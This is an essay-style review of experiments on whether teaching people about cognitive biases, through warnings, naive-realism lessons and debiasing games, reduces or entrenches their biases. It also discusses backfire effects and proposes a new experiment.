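Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that people's opinions can diverge after they read the same evidence, even if they evaluate it without bias. This could happen, for example, if each side had good reason to trust a different research method, and the method it trusted happened to give the result it expected. That would not explain the 1979 results, because Lord, Ross and Lepper varied which method went with which conclusion.

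Prior beliefs also affect how participants read tables unrelated to party politics. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about subjects such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Republicans and Democrats did not differ in how accurately they read them. But 86% of those who saw a table comparing symptoms said it showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, although many of them had been given a version that showed the reverse. Presumably they answered from what they already believed about COVID-19.

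Such beliefs might explain some of what Kahan's team found. A numerate person who believes that gun bans reduce crime may recheck a table that seems to contradict this, just as an accountant rechecks a surprising total, without thinking about her friends. Rechecking only surprising results would save effort, but misstating what the table shows would still be a mistake, since the question was about the table and not about gun bans in general.

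The evidence on this explanation is divided. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 American adults for their opinions before showing them the tables. Numeracy did not increase the influence of people's politics, but it did increase the influence of their prior opinions, even about the skin cream, which 57% expected to make rashes worse. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and their participants' overall accuracy was no better than guessing. Stagnaro and colleagues also asked for prior beliefs. Their participants were about 8 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer agreed with their politics, and about 6 points more likely when it agreed with their prior beliefs. Numeracy did not increase either effect.

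### From political knowledge to knowledge of biases

None of these researchers measured what people knew about cognitive biases. People can use knowledge of biases against almost any opponent, so it may be even easier to misuse than expertise in gun laws. But they also learn that their own judgement is likely to go wrong, which they wouldn't learn from studying presidential vetoes or percentages. The research on political knowledge therefore can't show whether a course on biases would make people more or less partisan.

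The studies of knowledge and numeracy also did not establish what teaching people either would do. Taber and Lodge compared students who already differed in political knowledge, rather than teaching politics to some and not others. The most knowledgeable students may have learned so much because they were already committed to one side and enjoyed following its political disputes. The same problem affects the small correlations between ability and the bias blind spot.

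The experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of a lesson. In the first, 974 people in Britain read a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or reduced support for Islamic extremism. They were more accurate when the correct answer matched their ideology. When they saw the table again with instructions on how to calculate the proportions, they favoured their own ideology slightly less. In the second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially.

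The instructions briefly taught people the arithmetic that supposedly helps partisans defend their beliefs. On average, the lesson did not make people more partisan, but it helped them only a little. Even that small improvement may have come partly from seeing the table again, since everyone saw it a second time with help. Ballarini and Sloman also found that when they made people weigh competing readings of a table before answering, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose the correct reading even when it contradicted their beliefs. This suggests that numerate people can use their skill against their own side when prompted. A 1984 sequel to the death penalty experiment tested such a prompt.

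## Experiments that warn people of a bias and then measure their judgements

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared a simple request to be fair with a prompt to "consider the opposite", which means imagining how one would judge evidence if it had pointed the other way. Its two experiments had 150 participants in all. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that supported their view and one that didn't. Some got no special instructions. The researchers asked others to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a juror weighing the evidence. The rest had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way.

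Asking people to be unbiased made little difference. They still preferred the study that agreed with them and still said their views had become firmer. People who considered the opposite showed both effects much less. In the other experiment, people tested an impression of somebody's personality, and considering the opposite again reduced bias more than being asked to be fair.

Asking people to be fair gives them no method, and most think they are being fair already. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007), a review of attempts to correct people's judgements, points out that extra effort helps only those who have a suitable strategy, while others will "just do the wrong thing with more gusto".

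Considering the opposite directly targets selective dismissal. The student who closed the page on the study of forty schools would have to ask herself whether she would have looked up its authors if they had found that phone bans raise marks. But answering that question wouldn't show her whether the study is any good. She could treat both sides alike by accepting every flawed study she reads. The death penalty experiment compared people's ratings of two studies but didn't check whether the ratings were accurate. It also didn't teach anyone about confirmation bias, so it tested the effect of a prompt, not of knowing about the bias.

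Kenyon and Beaulac summarise a 1982 review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff of attempts to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen and that one saw it coming. Describing the bias to people and asking them to avoid it did not work very well. Neither did making them care more about accuracy, or having them diagnose the bias in other people before they thought about their own reasoning. There is no sign in these results that learning about hindsight bias made it worse, but they suggest that practice at diagnosing other people's mistakes does not automatically help people with their own.

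### Correcting too much

Some warnings do change people's judgements, but by the wrong amount. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty, Wegener and White (1998) studied how much people's opinion of a speaker affects their opinion of his proposal. They gave 120 students at Ohio State University an interview with a college official who had once worked at the rival University of Michigan. In one version he praised Ohio State's students, and in the other he called them less mature than Michigan's. The students then read his speech, which gave either four strong or four weak arguments for a compulsory exam before graduation.

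Before giving their opinion of the exam, half of the students read a warning not to let "non-speech factors", such as their view of the speaker, influence their ratings. The others got no warning. The researchers scored opinions on a scale where zero was roughly average and higher was more favourable. Without the warning, students who had read the likeable interview scored 0.18 and those who had read the unpleasant one scored -0.35. With the warning, the scores were -0.07 and 0.23, so the exam was slightly more popular when the unpleasant man proposed it. Most of the change came from students who disliked him.

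The warning did not make students better at judging arguments. Those who read strong arguments were more favourable than those who read weak ones (0.29 against -0.29), and this difference was about the same with and without the warning. The students had adjusted their conclusions without examining the speech more carefully.

A second experiment, with 56 students and only the strong arguments, showed how such an adjustment can create a bias. Some students had good reason to read carefully because the exam might start the next year. For the others it was ten years away, and they had to memorise a seven-digit number while they read. Opinion scores ran from -16 to 16. Among unwarned, distracted students, the likeable speaker won much more support than the unpleasant one (12.1 against 6.0). Among unwarned, careful readers, the speaker made hardly any difference (9.0 against 8.4), so they had no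 bias to correct.

The warning affected both groups similarly. Averaged across them, it raised support for the unpleasant speaker's proposal from 7.2 to 11.6 and lowered support for the likeable speaker's from 10.6 to 9.3, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The careful readers had corrected for an influence that wasn't there, and ended up favouring the proposal of the man they disliked. The figures are rough because each of the eight conditions had only about seven students, but the reversal resembles the one in the larger experiment.

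Petty and colleagues attribute this to people correcting for the bias they think they have. To do so, people must look for a bias, find one, form an idea of its direction and size, and be willing and able to adjust their judgement. If they are wrong about the direction or size, the adjustment will be wrong too. A student who has just learned about confirmation bias might mark down a sound article because she agrees with it. This differs from the failing Paul and Yudkowsky feared, because she would be trying to apply the lesson honestly.

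A football match during the second experiment suggests when people won't apply such a warning to themselves. About halfway through the experiment, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State team for the second year in a row. When the researchers separately analysed the students tested after the match, they found that the warning had no effect on these students' opinions. On a scale from 1 to 11, these students rated their effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker at 4.9, compared with 7.5 among those tested before the match. Petty and colleagues suspect that people may not correct for strong dislike, particularly when they feel it is justified. Students weren't randomly assigned to take part before or after the match, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But people in political disputes often feel that their dislike of the other side is justified, so a brief warning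 may have little effect on them.

### Lessons on naive realism

Naive realism, the tendency to mistake one's own view for plain fact, is a useful test case because people who learn about it can easily turn the lesson into an accusation against their opponents. In *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014) tested this lesson with people on both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They ran three experiments, two with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens of Israel, and randomly assigned participants to read either a text about naive realism or a neutral one.

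The lesson defined the bias and explained that it makes conflicts worse. It illustrated this with quarrels between married couples in the first experiment and the conflict between Protestants and Catholics in Northern Ireland in the second. It did not mention the conflict the participants were living through. In the second experiment, the researchers measured openness by asking participants, for instance, how willing they were to watch films that presented the other side's view, or to meet someone from the other side and listen to their view.

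Hawkish participants, both Jewish and Palestinian, said they were more open to the other side's account of the conflict if they had read about naive realism. The lesson had no such effect on dovish participants, who were less attached to their own side's account to begin with. Three of the researchers, Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin, report in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that in the third experiment, hawkish participants who had read about naive realism were better than dovish ones at recognising it in themselves. If people used such lessons only against their opponents, the most committed partisans should have been the least likely to recognise the bias in themselves.

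However, the participants only said they were willing to listen. The lesson criticised people who reject other points of view, so participants could tell which answer would look good. A hawkish participant might also agree to watch a film and then dismiss everything in it. Willingness to listen is a step towards better reasoning, because people cannot weigh evidence they refuse to hear, but the results do not show how participants would have judged that evidence.

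López-Rodríguez, Halperin and colleagues (2021) tested the idea again in *Awareness of the Psychological Bias of Naïve Realism Can Increase Acceptance of Cultural Differences*. They worked in Almería, a province in southern Spain with many Moroccan immigrants and strong support for the anti-immigration party Vox. Their text described only the bias, including how it leads people to ignore information that doesn't fit their worldview, and left out the passage about conflicts. In the first two experiments, the comparison group read nothing. In the third, it read a text of similar length about being absorbed in one's work.

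The researchers measured participants' openness to information about the Moroccan view of integration, using questions adapted from the Israeli study. They also measured acceptance of cultural differences by asking, for example, whether it irritated them to hear Moroccans speaking their own language. Both scales ran from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Participants | Openness (lesson / no lesson) | Acceptance (lesson / no lesson) |
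|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 4.06 / 3.84 | 3.95 / 3.69, significant |
| 2 | 234 | 4.18 / 3.87, significant | 3.84 / 3.67 |
| 3 | 373 | no significant difference | 4.15 / 3.85, significant |

The lesson improved acceptance in the first and third experiments and openness in the second. Openness increased only among people with medium or high prejudice against Moroccans, which resembles the finding about hawkish Israelis. In the third experiment, however, the lesson's effect did not depend on prejudice. The effects were small, with a d of about 0.34 for acceptance in the third experiment.

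The researchers also weakened the comparison by excluding people who read the lesson too quickly or could not say anything sensible about it. In the second experiment, this left 85 people in the group that read the lesson and 149 in the group that read nothing. People who read a text about bias carefully may be more open-minded than those who don't, so part of the difference between the groups could have existed before the lesson. This is less of a worry because the groups started with similar levels of prejudice.

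The third experiment also tested whether people applied the lesson to themselves. Those who had read it rated themselves less favourably relative to other people than the comparison group did (2.94 against 3.15 out of 5), on questions such as whether they were more objective than most. Like the lesson on the limits of introspection, it seems to have made people a little more modest. But they were just as likely as the comparison group to say that they analysed reality better than most people, which is close to what researchers mean by the bias blind spot. López-Rodríguez and colleagues did not ask participants how biased they thought their opponents were.

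### A warning about following one's party

A more recent experiment measured political opinions instead of willingness to listen. Many voters support a policy more readily when they hear their own party supports it. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, tested whether warning people about this bias would weaken it. The article is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the study's plan before the results were known, which gives researchers less freedom to pick out the findings they like.

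The experiment had 798 American participants, and Ferrari analysed the answers of those who leaned towards one of the two main parties. All of them read a request to think carefully. A randomly chosen group also read that their own party's members of Congress sometimes support policies that many of the party's voters would reject if they thought about them carefully. This group then read the same about the other party.

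Participants then said whether they supported each of eight policies. Four were familiar, such as raising the minimum wage or taxing the rich more, and four were obscure, such as a bigger budget for institutes of oceanography. For each policy, participants learned that Republicans in Congress were in favour and Democrats against, learned the reverse, or learned nothing about the parties' positions. The table shows how many percentage points the party information raised or lowered support, compared with giving none.

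| Information | Voters | Effect without warning | Effect with warning | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for, Democrats against | Republican | +30.4 | +16.6 | -13.8 (-24.9 to -2.6) |
| Republicans for, Democrats against | Democratic | -20.2 | -14.2 | +6.0 (-0.8 to 12.9) |
| Democrats for, Republicans against | Republican | -26.0 | -30.0 | -4.0 (-15.1 to 7.2) |
| Democrats for, Republicans against | Democratic | +5.2 | +5.7 | +0.5 (-5.6 to 6.5) |

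The warning cut the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republican voters by almost half. It may also have cut the effect on Democratic voters by about a third, but the interval for that estimate just includes zero. When the Democrats endorsed a policy, the warning made no detectable difference to anyone. Democratic voters had little room to change, since 85% of them supported the policies without being told the parties' positions. This does not explain the result for Republican voters, who still rejected policies that their party opposed.

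The wording may be part of the reason, because the warning mentioned policies that parties support but not policies they oppose. The warning may also have suited some endorsements better than others. Participants sometimes read that Republicans in Congress wanted to tax the rich more, which many would have found surprising. A Republican who had just read that the party's politicians sometimes support things its voters wouldn't like could easily have taken this as an example. When Ferrari looked at the eight policies one by one, the warning had a statistically significant effect only for taxing the rich, and only when Republicans supposedly supported it. However, each of these tests had far less data than the main analysis.

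Republicans who were warned of the bias relied less on information that would otherwise have drawn them towards their own party's position. This is evidence against the concern that people apply such lessons only to the other side, though a warning that names both parties makes that harder. Participants always learned both parties' positions, so it is impossible to tell whether Republicans gave less weight to their own party's support or to the Democrats' opposition.

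The results do not show whether the warned voters made better decisions. Whether to raise the minimum wage is partly a question of values, so the researcher could not mark the answers as right or wrong. A party's endorsement also gives voters useful information, especially about obscure policies, because the party usually has similar aims and has spent more time on the details. Warned participants of both parties were less inclined to call endorsements a reliable guide to what a policy contains. They may have been right to doubt endorsements, or they may have become too distrustful of them.

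### When trying harder makes a bias worse

Some writers think that trying to be fair can strengthen a bias. Kenyon and Beaulac cite a 2000 study by Cynthia Frantz and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman as evidence against the idea that people can remove a bias by sternly telling themselves to avoid it. They also cite Frantz's later remark that asking "Am I being fair?" gives the bias another chance to operate and leaves the person more convinced that her judgement is unbiased. The student might ask herself this about the study of forty schools, review its authors' faults again, and decide that she has been perfectly fair.

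Someone who asks herself whether she has been fair may become surer of her belief, or she may notice that she has not been fair. Researchers can find out which is more common only by comparing people who ask themselves this question with people who don't, and measuring how sure both groups are before and after. In the 1984 death penalty experiment, people whom researchers asked to be unbiased did about as badly as people who got no instructions, which suggests that the request was useless rather than harmful.

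There is better evidence that one version of considering the opposite can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Most of the students also read either that the British had won or that the Gurkhas had. The researchers then asked them to list two or ten ways the losing side could have won. Listing such alternatives is a standard remedy for hindsight bias. If it works by giving people reasons to doubt that the result was inevitable, listing ten should help more than listing two.

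In the first experiment, with 56 students, the opposite happened. Students who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning. Among those who knew the result, students who had listed two ways the losers could have won gave the losers a 45% chance. Those who had tried to list ten gave them only 24%, although they listed nearly seven on average.

The second experiment, with 79 students, added a group that knew the result but didn't list anything. The researchers asked how likely the winner's victory would have seemed if the students had not known about it. Students who did not know the result gave 48%. Those who knew it and listed nothing gave 58%, a hindsight bias of about 10 points. Trying to list ten alternatives raised the figure to 68%, doubling the bias. Those who listed two gave 54%, which was not significantly different from listing none, so the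 experiment doesn't show that a short list helps.

Sanna and colleagues think that people draw conclusions from how hard a task feels, so students who struggle to think of ten ways the Gurkhas could have won infer that there cannot be many. In an earlier study, people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling twelve times they had been assertive than after recalling six. The result reversed when the experimenters told people that the background music might make it hard to remember, because people no longer took the difficulty as a sign that they were rarely assertive.

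When people read a list of arguments that somebody else wrote, a longer list persuades them more, so the last few ideas on a long list cannot be that bad. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) got a similar backfire by having people contract their brow muscles, as they do when concentrating hard, while they thought about other possible outcomes. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 article by Sanna and Schwarz, describes the same effect with a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election. Trying to list twelve ways the event could have gone differently increased hindsight bias, except among participants who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

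These are among the clearest cases of a debiasing method doing harm, but they do not closely match Yudkowsky's claim. The students were not taught about hindsight bias, so they could not use that knowledge against anyone. They presumably also had no stake in a war fought two centuries ago. Schwarz and colleagues describe a study of something students did care about, whether they would do well in their first psychology exam. Four weeks before the exam, students who listed no reasons were as optimistic as those who listed three reasons why they would succeed. Five minutes before it, students who listed no reasons were as pessimistic as those who listed three reasons why they might fail. Asking some students for twelve reasons reversed the effects of thinking about success and failure.

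A conscientious student could therefore become more confident in phone bans by looking for reasons to doubt them. If she tries to list ten reasons why bans might not raise marks and runs out after four, she may conclude that there is little case against them, when she might have run out because she has read only two articles. The question in the death penalty experiment avoids this problem, because she can ask herself how she would have rated a study with the opposite result without having to list reasons.

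*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that considering alternatives made judgements less biased. People who explain why something might happen tend to think it more likely afterwards. In three experiments, Hirt and Markman asked some participants to explain one possible outcome and others to explain two. Thinking about any plausible alternative, not just the direct opposite, led people to imagine several outcomes and reduced this bias. The article therefore supports considering alternatives as a remedy and is not evidence of backfire, although some writers cite it as evidence of harm. Kenyon and Beaulac cite it, alongside the research discussed here, for the statement that trying to debias oneself can make one's biases worse.

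### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the whole claim. The death penalty experiment gave people unwelcome evidence but no lesson on bias. The naive realism experiments taught people about bias but measured their openness and attitudes, not how they judged evidence. Ferrari warned participants and measured their political opinions, but gave them no studies to accept or reject. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some participants to learn about confirmation bias, given all participants unwelcome evidence, and then measured both how often they dismissed it as biased and how much their beliefs changed.

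Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit people with firm views for or against phone bans and ask how confident they were. One group would read a short lesson on confirmation bias like those in introductory psychology courses. A second would read an equally long lesson on an unrelated subject, such as memory. A third would read the lesson on confirmation bias and then look for the bias in one of their own opinions, since Paul and Yudkowsky both thought that the harm comes from lessons that leave this step out. A fourth would learn why studies need comparison groups. Including this group would show whether lessons about bias have effects that other lessons in judging evidence do not.

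Straight after the lesson, the researchers would ask participants again how confident they were about phone bans. Participants would then read a mixture of sound and flawed reports on the bans, as in the invented experiment with forty reports. This part would look like a separate study, so that they would be less likely to guess its purpose. Each report would have two versions with identical methods and opposite results, so that the same methods would produce a welcome result for some participants and an unwelcome one for others. Participants would say whether they accepted each report and explain why in their own words. Assistants who did not know which lesson a participant had read would count how many explanations called the authors biased and how many named a fault in the study. Finally, participants would rate their confidence about phone bans again.

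Participants' explanations for rejecting reports would help to show whether the lesson made them dismiss more sound evidence or only changed the reasons they gave. For example, people who learned about memory might reject four out of ten sound but unwelcome reports and blame the authors' bias for one of them. If those who learned about confirmation bias also reject four but blame bias for three, the lesson has given them a new excuse for rejections they would have made anyway. It has caused selective dismissal only if they reject more than four while accepting as many welcome reports as the memory group.

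The study would have to be larger than most studies of warnings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, a realistic effect for a short lesson, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 for all four. They should also test the participants again some weeks later, because most experiments on warnings measured people's judgements within minutes, when the lesson was fresh and it was fairly obvious that they should apply it.

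## Trials of training against cognitive biases

Unlike a warning, which takes a few seconds to read, training can last an hour or more and give trainees practice and feedback. Early researchers tried it partly to learn how robust the biases were. In his 1982 review, *Debiasing*, Fischhoff compared the work to the way engineers load a design until it breaks. A bias that persists despite every attempt to remove it is probably not an accident of one experiment, while removing a bias improves people's judgement.

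Fischhoff covered hindsight bias and overconfidence, and sorted the remedies by where they place the fault. If the task is unfair or confusing, clearer instructions and higher stakes should help. If people lack a skill, they may need warnings, explanations, feedback or long practice. If they have the skill but the problem does not bring it out, the remedy is to present the problem differently. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research by the company where Fischhoff worked, summarises his findings. Warnings and appeals to be careful did no more for overconfidence than for hindsight bias, and clearer instructions and higher stakes did not help either. What helped was intensive training with feedback on people's own answers, or having them write down why their preferred answer might be wrong. (This was twenty years before Sanna and colleagues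 found that asking for too many reasons can backfire.)

In one of the company's own studies, Sarah Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put 500 general-knowledge questions to twelve untrained people, fifteen people who had trained in judging probabilities a year earlier, and eight academics who knew the research on overconfidence. The untrained people were overconfident on all but the easiest questions. The academics were underconfident. They had applied the research to themselves, unlike the man in Yudkowsky's essay who used it only against experts, but mainly by lowering their probabilities across the board. They were still poor at telling the questions they could answer from the ones they couldn't. Perceptronics concluded that people can get no more than this kind of correction from reading the literature. Such a correction resembles blanket distrust of oneself. Eight people answering trivia questions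 are not much evidence, though, and none of them had any reason to defend a wrong answer.

### The case for training the public

In *Giving Debiasing Away* (2009), Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield argue that training people against cognitive biases might reduce war and terrorism. They write that the deadliest political movements of the twentieth century shared an unshakeable conviction that their own side was right and its opponents were wrong and despicable. They think confirmation bias feeds such convictions, and that naive realism and the bias blind spot contribute, so training many people against confirmation bias could make extremism less common.

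"Giving Debiasing Away" (2009) admits that psychologists were not close to knowing whether training people against cognitive biases would work. A database search in 2008 found 1,211 references to cognitive biases and only 158 to debiasing. A short tutorial on confirmation bias reduced the bias in some studies but not in others. The psychologist Hal Arkes had called such teaching "absolutely worthless" on its own, because people are usually unaware of what influences their judgements.

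Their account of how extremism arises is also open to doubt. They point to regimes such as Nazi Germany, which controlled what schoolchildren could read. But a child who has heard only one side of a question may believe it without any bias, because all her evidence supports it. A lesson on confirmation bias would do little for her unless she could also get the other side's books.

Lilienfeld and colleagues list several ways in which training could fail. People may think they don't need it, may not apply it outside the classroom, or may hate their opponents too much for a lesson in reasoning to matter. Training could even backfire, since people who meet a weak version of an argument sometimes become more resistant to the strong version. The list does not include the danger that trainees will use the lesson against their opponents. Lilienfeld and colleagues count it as a possible benefit that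 people who understand an opposing view can find the errors in it. Their example is a terrorist who wrongly believes that the West intends to exterminate his religion. Finding that error is legitimate because the belief itself is false, whether or not the believer is biased. But Richard Paul complained about students who become good at finding errors only in views they oppose.

### A detective game and a video

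US intelligence funded more ambitious trials. In 2005 a commission reported to the US president that analysts had been so sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they discounted evidence to the contrary. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later paid for games and videos to train people against six biases. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with these games and videos.

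The first trial dealt with confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error, which is explaining people's behavior by their character when their situation explains it better. In Pittsburgh, 243 people were randomly assigned to watch a half-hour video or play a game for about an hour. In the video, a narrator defined the biases, actors demonstrated them, and viewers learned some remedies, such as considering other explanations.

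In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players search for a missing neighbour and clear her of a crime. They test hunches and judge other characters, and their choices show how biased they are. After each level, experts explain the biases. Players then estimate how biased they have been before seeing how biased their choices were. They finish with practice problems and learn immediately whether they answered correctly.

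The score gives players evidence about their own bias that doesn't come from introspection, which readers of a textbook don't get. It is a modest version of the oxygen detector that Ballantyne thought people needed. The score works because the designers know the right answers to the game's problems, which they wouldn't know in a dispute about phone bans.

Participants took tests of all three biases before the training, straight after it and eight weeks later. The table gives effect sizes for the drop in their bias since the first test.

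| | Game, at once | Game, 8 weeks | Video, at once | Video, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The second experiment, with 238 people, used a different game and video. These covered anchoring (being pulled towards the first number one considers), representativeness, and projection (assuming that others think and feel as one does). Overall bias fell by 32% straight after the game and 26% straight after the video. Twelve weeks later, it was still 24% lower with the game and 19% lower with the video.

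These figures are probably too high, because Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group and people may improve just by taking similar tests again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment in which people who watched a video on an unrelated subject were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than people who played the games. In the first Pittsburgh experiment, the researchers tested six forms of confirmation bias, of which the game taught only three. After eight weeks, players' bias had fallen by 0.65 on the forms the game had not taught and by 0.24 on those it had. What players learned may have carried over remarkably well to the other forms, but practice with the tests could also have produced some of the improvement.

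The comparison between the game and the video is more trustworthy because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. The game reduced all three biases in the table more than the video did, both immediately and after eight weeks. But the video was better at teaching people to recognise the biases. On a recognition test scored from 0 to 100, viewers rose from 35 to 69 and players from 36 to 59. So the viewers learned more about biases than the players but reduced their own less. This fits Fischhoff's finding that explanation alone does little to reduce bias. It does not suggest that knowledge harmed the viewers, who also became less biased, at least on these tests.

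### What happened to the blind spot

Wang and Jeon's surveys raised the possibility that teaching people how common bias is would widen the blind spot, as Paul and Yudkowsky feared. But in the Pittsburgh trial, training narrowed the blind spot, which was still narrower two months later.

Other trials mostly had similar results. Korteling and colleagues describe three experiments with another game, involving more than 1,900 people in all, in which players' blind spots were smaller eight weeks later. However, they also report a trial with 234 people in which neither a game nor a video reduced the blind spot. It grew slightly among those who watched the video, but the increase could have been due to chance.

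However, participants had learned about the blind spot from the game and video, so they knew which answer would show that they had understood the lesson. They also rated their own bias relative to that of their peers. A woman who has learned to rate herself as no less biased than the average person may still think that opponents of phone bans are far more biased than she is.

### A disguised test in Paris

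People who have just learned about a bias may avoid it on a test that is obviously about that bias but forget about it elsewhere. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training had an effect when nothing would remind trainees of the lesson. They offered the game *Missing* to students at the business school HEC Paris as training in managerial decisions. The students also solved a business case in an ordinary class with a different teacher, without being told that it was connected with the game.

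In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and by itself it seemed inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the temperatures of the races without a failure. Comparing the two showed that the engine was almost certain to fail. The case imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986.

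The game had taught the students to look for cases that would contradict a rule. For instance, someone testing whether phone bans raise marks should look for schools that banned phones and saw no rise. The game had also taught them to find the cause of a result by changing one thing at a time, using the example of a cake with unusual ingredients, and to ask questions that might disprove a guess about someone's personality. None of the exercises involved graphs or racing.

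Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it. The article describes trained students as 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but the drop from 72.2% to 58.8% is a relative reduction of 19%, or about 13 more students in every hundred choosing correctly. Students who had trained more than six weeks earlier did nearly as well as those who had trained within the previous eleven days, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

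Students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, so keener or more careful students may have trained earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people question an obvious answer, though the training might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found the same effect when they adjusted for this score and for grades. They also compared only students who trained within a day of the case, before or after, since these students should have been much alike. Half of those who trained before the case chose to race, against 86% of those who trained after it. The comparison included only 50 students, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but the result makes it less likely that differences in character between students who trained early and late explain the effect.

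The results show less clearly what the trained students did better. They wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07 on average), but not detectably more arguments against it. They also made no more use of temperature, the fact that should have decided the case. A student who had only learned to reject the option a case seems to favour would also have withdrawn from the race. Trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but this does not rule out greater caution, because people can prefer the safe option without feeling unsure. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have shown whether the training improved students' judgement or made them more inclined to say no.

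The drop in confidence still matters here because it is the opposite of entrenchment. Trained students also had smaller blind spots than untrained ones (d = 0.50), so the Pittsburgh result does not come entirely from people taking the same kind of test twice. But business students don't come to class with long-held beliefs about a racing engine, so the findings may not apply to beliefs people already hold.

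### Whether training lasts and spreads

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that tested trainees at least two weeks after training, or that measured their behavior in a realistic setting unlike the training. They found twelve, all of which tested whether the effects lasted. Several found improvements after eight or twelve weeks, more often with games than with videos. Only the Paris study met their standard for transfer to a realistic setting. Nearly all the others came from intelligence-funded research on the same group of biases and used similar games and tests, so their results are not fully independent.

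Trainees may be learning a "trick", such as looking for counterexamples whenever a problem presents a hypothesis, while still remembering and interpreting the news in ways that suit them. Hahn and Harris warn that "confirmation bias" covers several different things, and the Paris case mostly tested one of them, how people check a hypothesis. Even experts have trouble applying a skill to a new subject. Morewedge and colleagues mention that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

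One of the twelve studies compared teaching definitions and remedies with teaching people to recognise the same mistake in different situations. A month later, among people who had learned about statistical errors, 58% of those who practised recognising similarities said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32% of those who learned definitions. Korteling and colleagues do not accept these self-reports as a measure of transfer, and research on the bias blind spot supports them, because people are poor at judging whether a bias has affected them.

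Some training may be too short to reduce biases. *Developing expert political judgment*, an article on training people to forecast world events, criticizes many earlier trials for using a single task, or a module of ten or fifteen minutes aimed at one bias. Semester-long courses give trainees far more practice, and *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports large effects from one such course.

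### The average trial

The average effect of 0.26 that Swaryandini and colleagues found is well below most of the figures from Pittsburgh, probably in part because the trials they pooled had control groups, which removes the gain from retaking a test. They also single out representativeness as hard to overcome, yet participants in the second Pittsburgh experiment improved most on that bias, with an effect above 1 even after twelve weeks. Either that training was unusually good or its tests overstated the improvement.

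Training worked especially badly against confirmation bias. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article by two of the researchers, says this bias "proved almost impossible to budge". The project began with a tweet by Elon Musk saying that young people should learn about biases, and the researchers went through 19,636 abstracts to find out whether he was right. Students could learn to understand confirmation bias, but when it mattered they still looked for information that agreed with them. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how firmly the trials rule out a small improvement.

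If this is correct, it is important to the claim that knowledge of biases does harm. A student who can define confirmation bias but is as prone to it as before has learned a new way to describe other people's reasoning without gaining any more control over her own. Yudkowsky thought this was dangerous. These trials did not establish whether such students accuse others of bias more often.

Educational games worked better than lectures, and teaching about several biases together worked better than teaching about one at a time. Overconfidence fell with good feedback. Swaryandini suggests a reason in the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025): people keep believing that they drive better than average, or that a home repair will take a weekend, because "no one ever tells us otherwise". Confirmation bias may be harder to treat because feedback is harder to give. Readers seldom find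 out what they would have believed if they had read different articles.

In *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, Stoycheff, Baruh and Cemalcılar (2026) randomly assigned 1,038 teachers and learners in more than one country to watch short videos about university life, covering 21 biases. Everyone saw a scene that invited a biased decision, and half also saw a segment with information that put the scene in a different light. The segment reduced biased decisions among teachers (d = 0.51) but had little effect on learners (d = 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve, the average teacher who saw the segment did better than about 70% of the teachers who did not. The equivalent figure for learners was about 54%.

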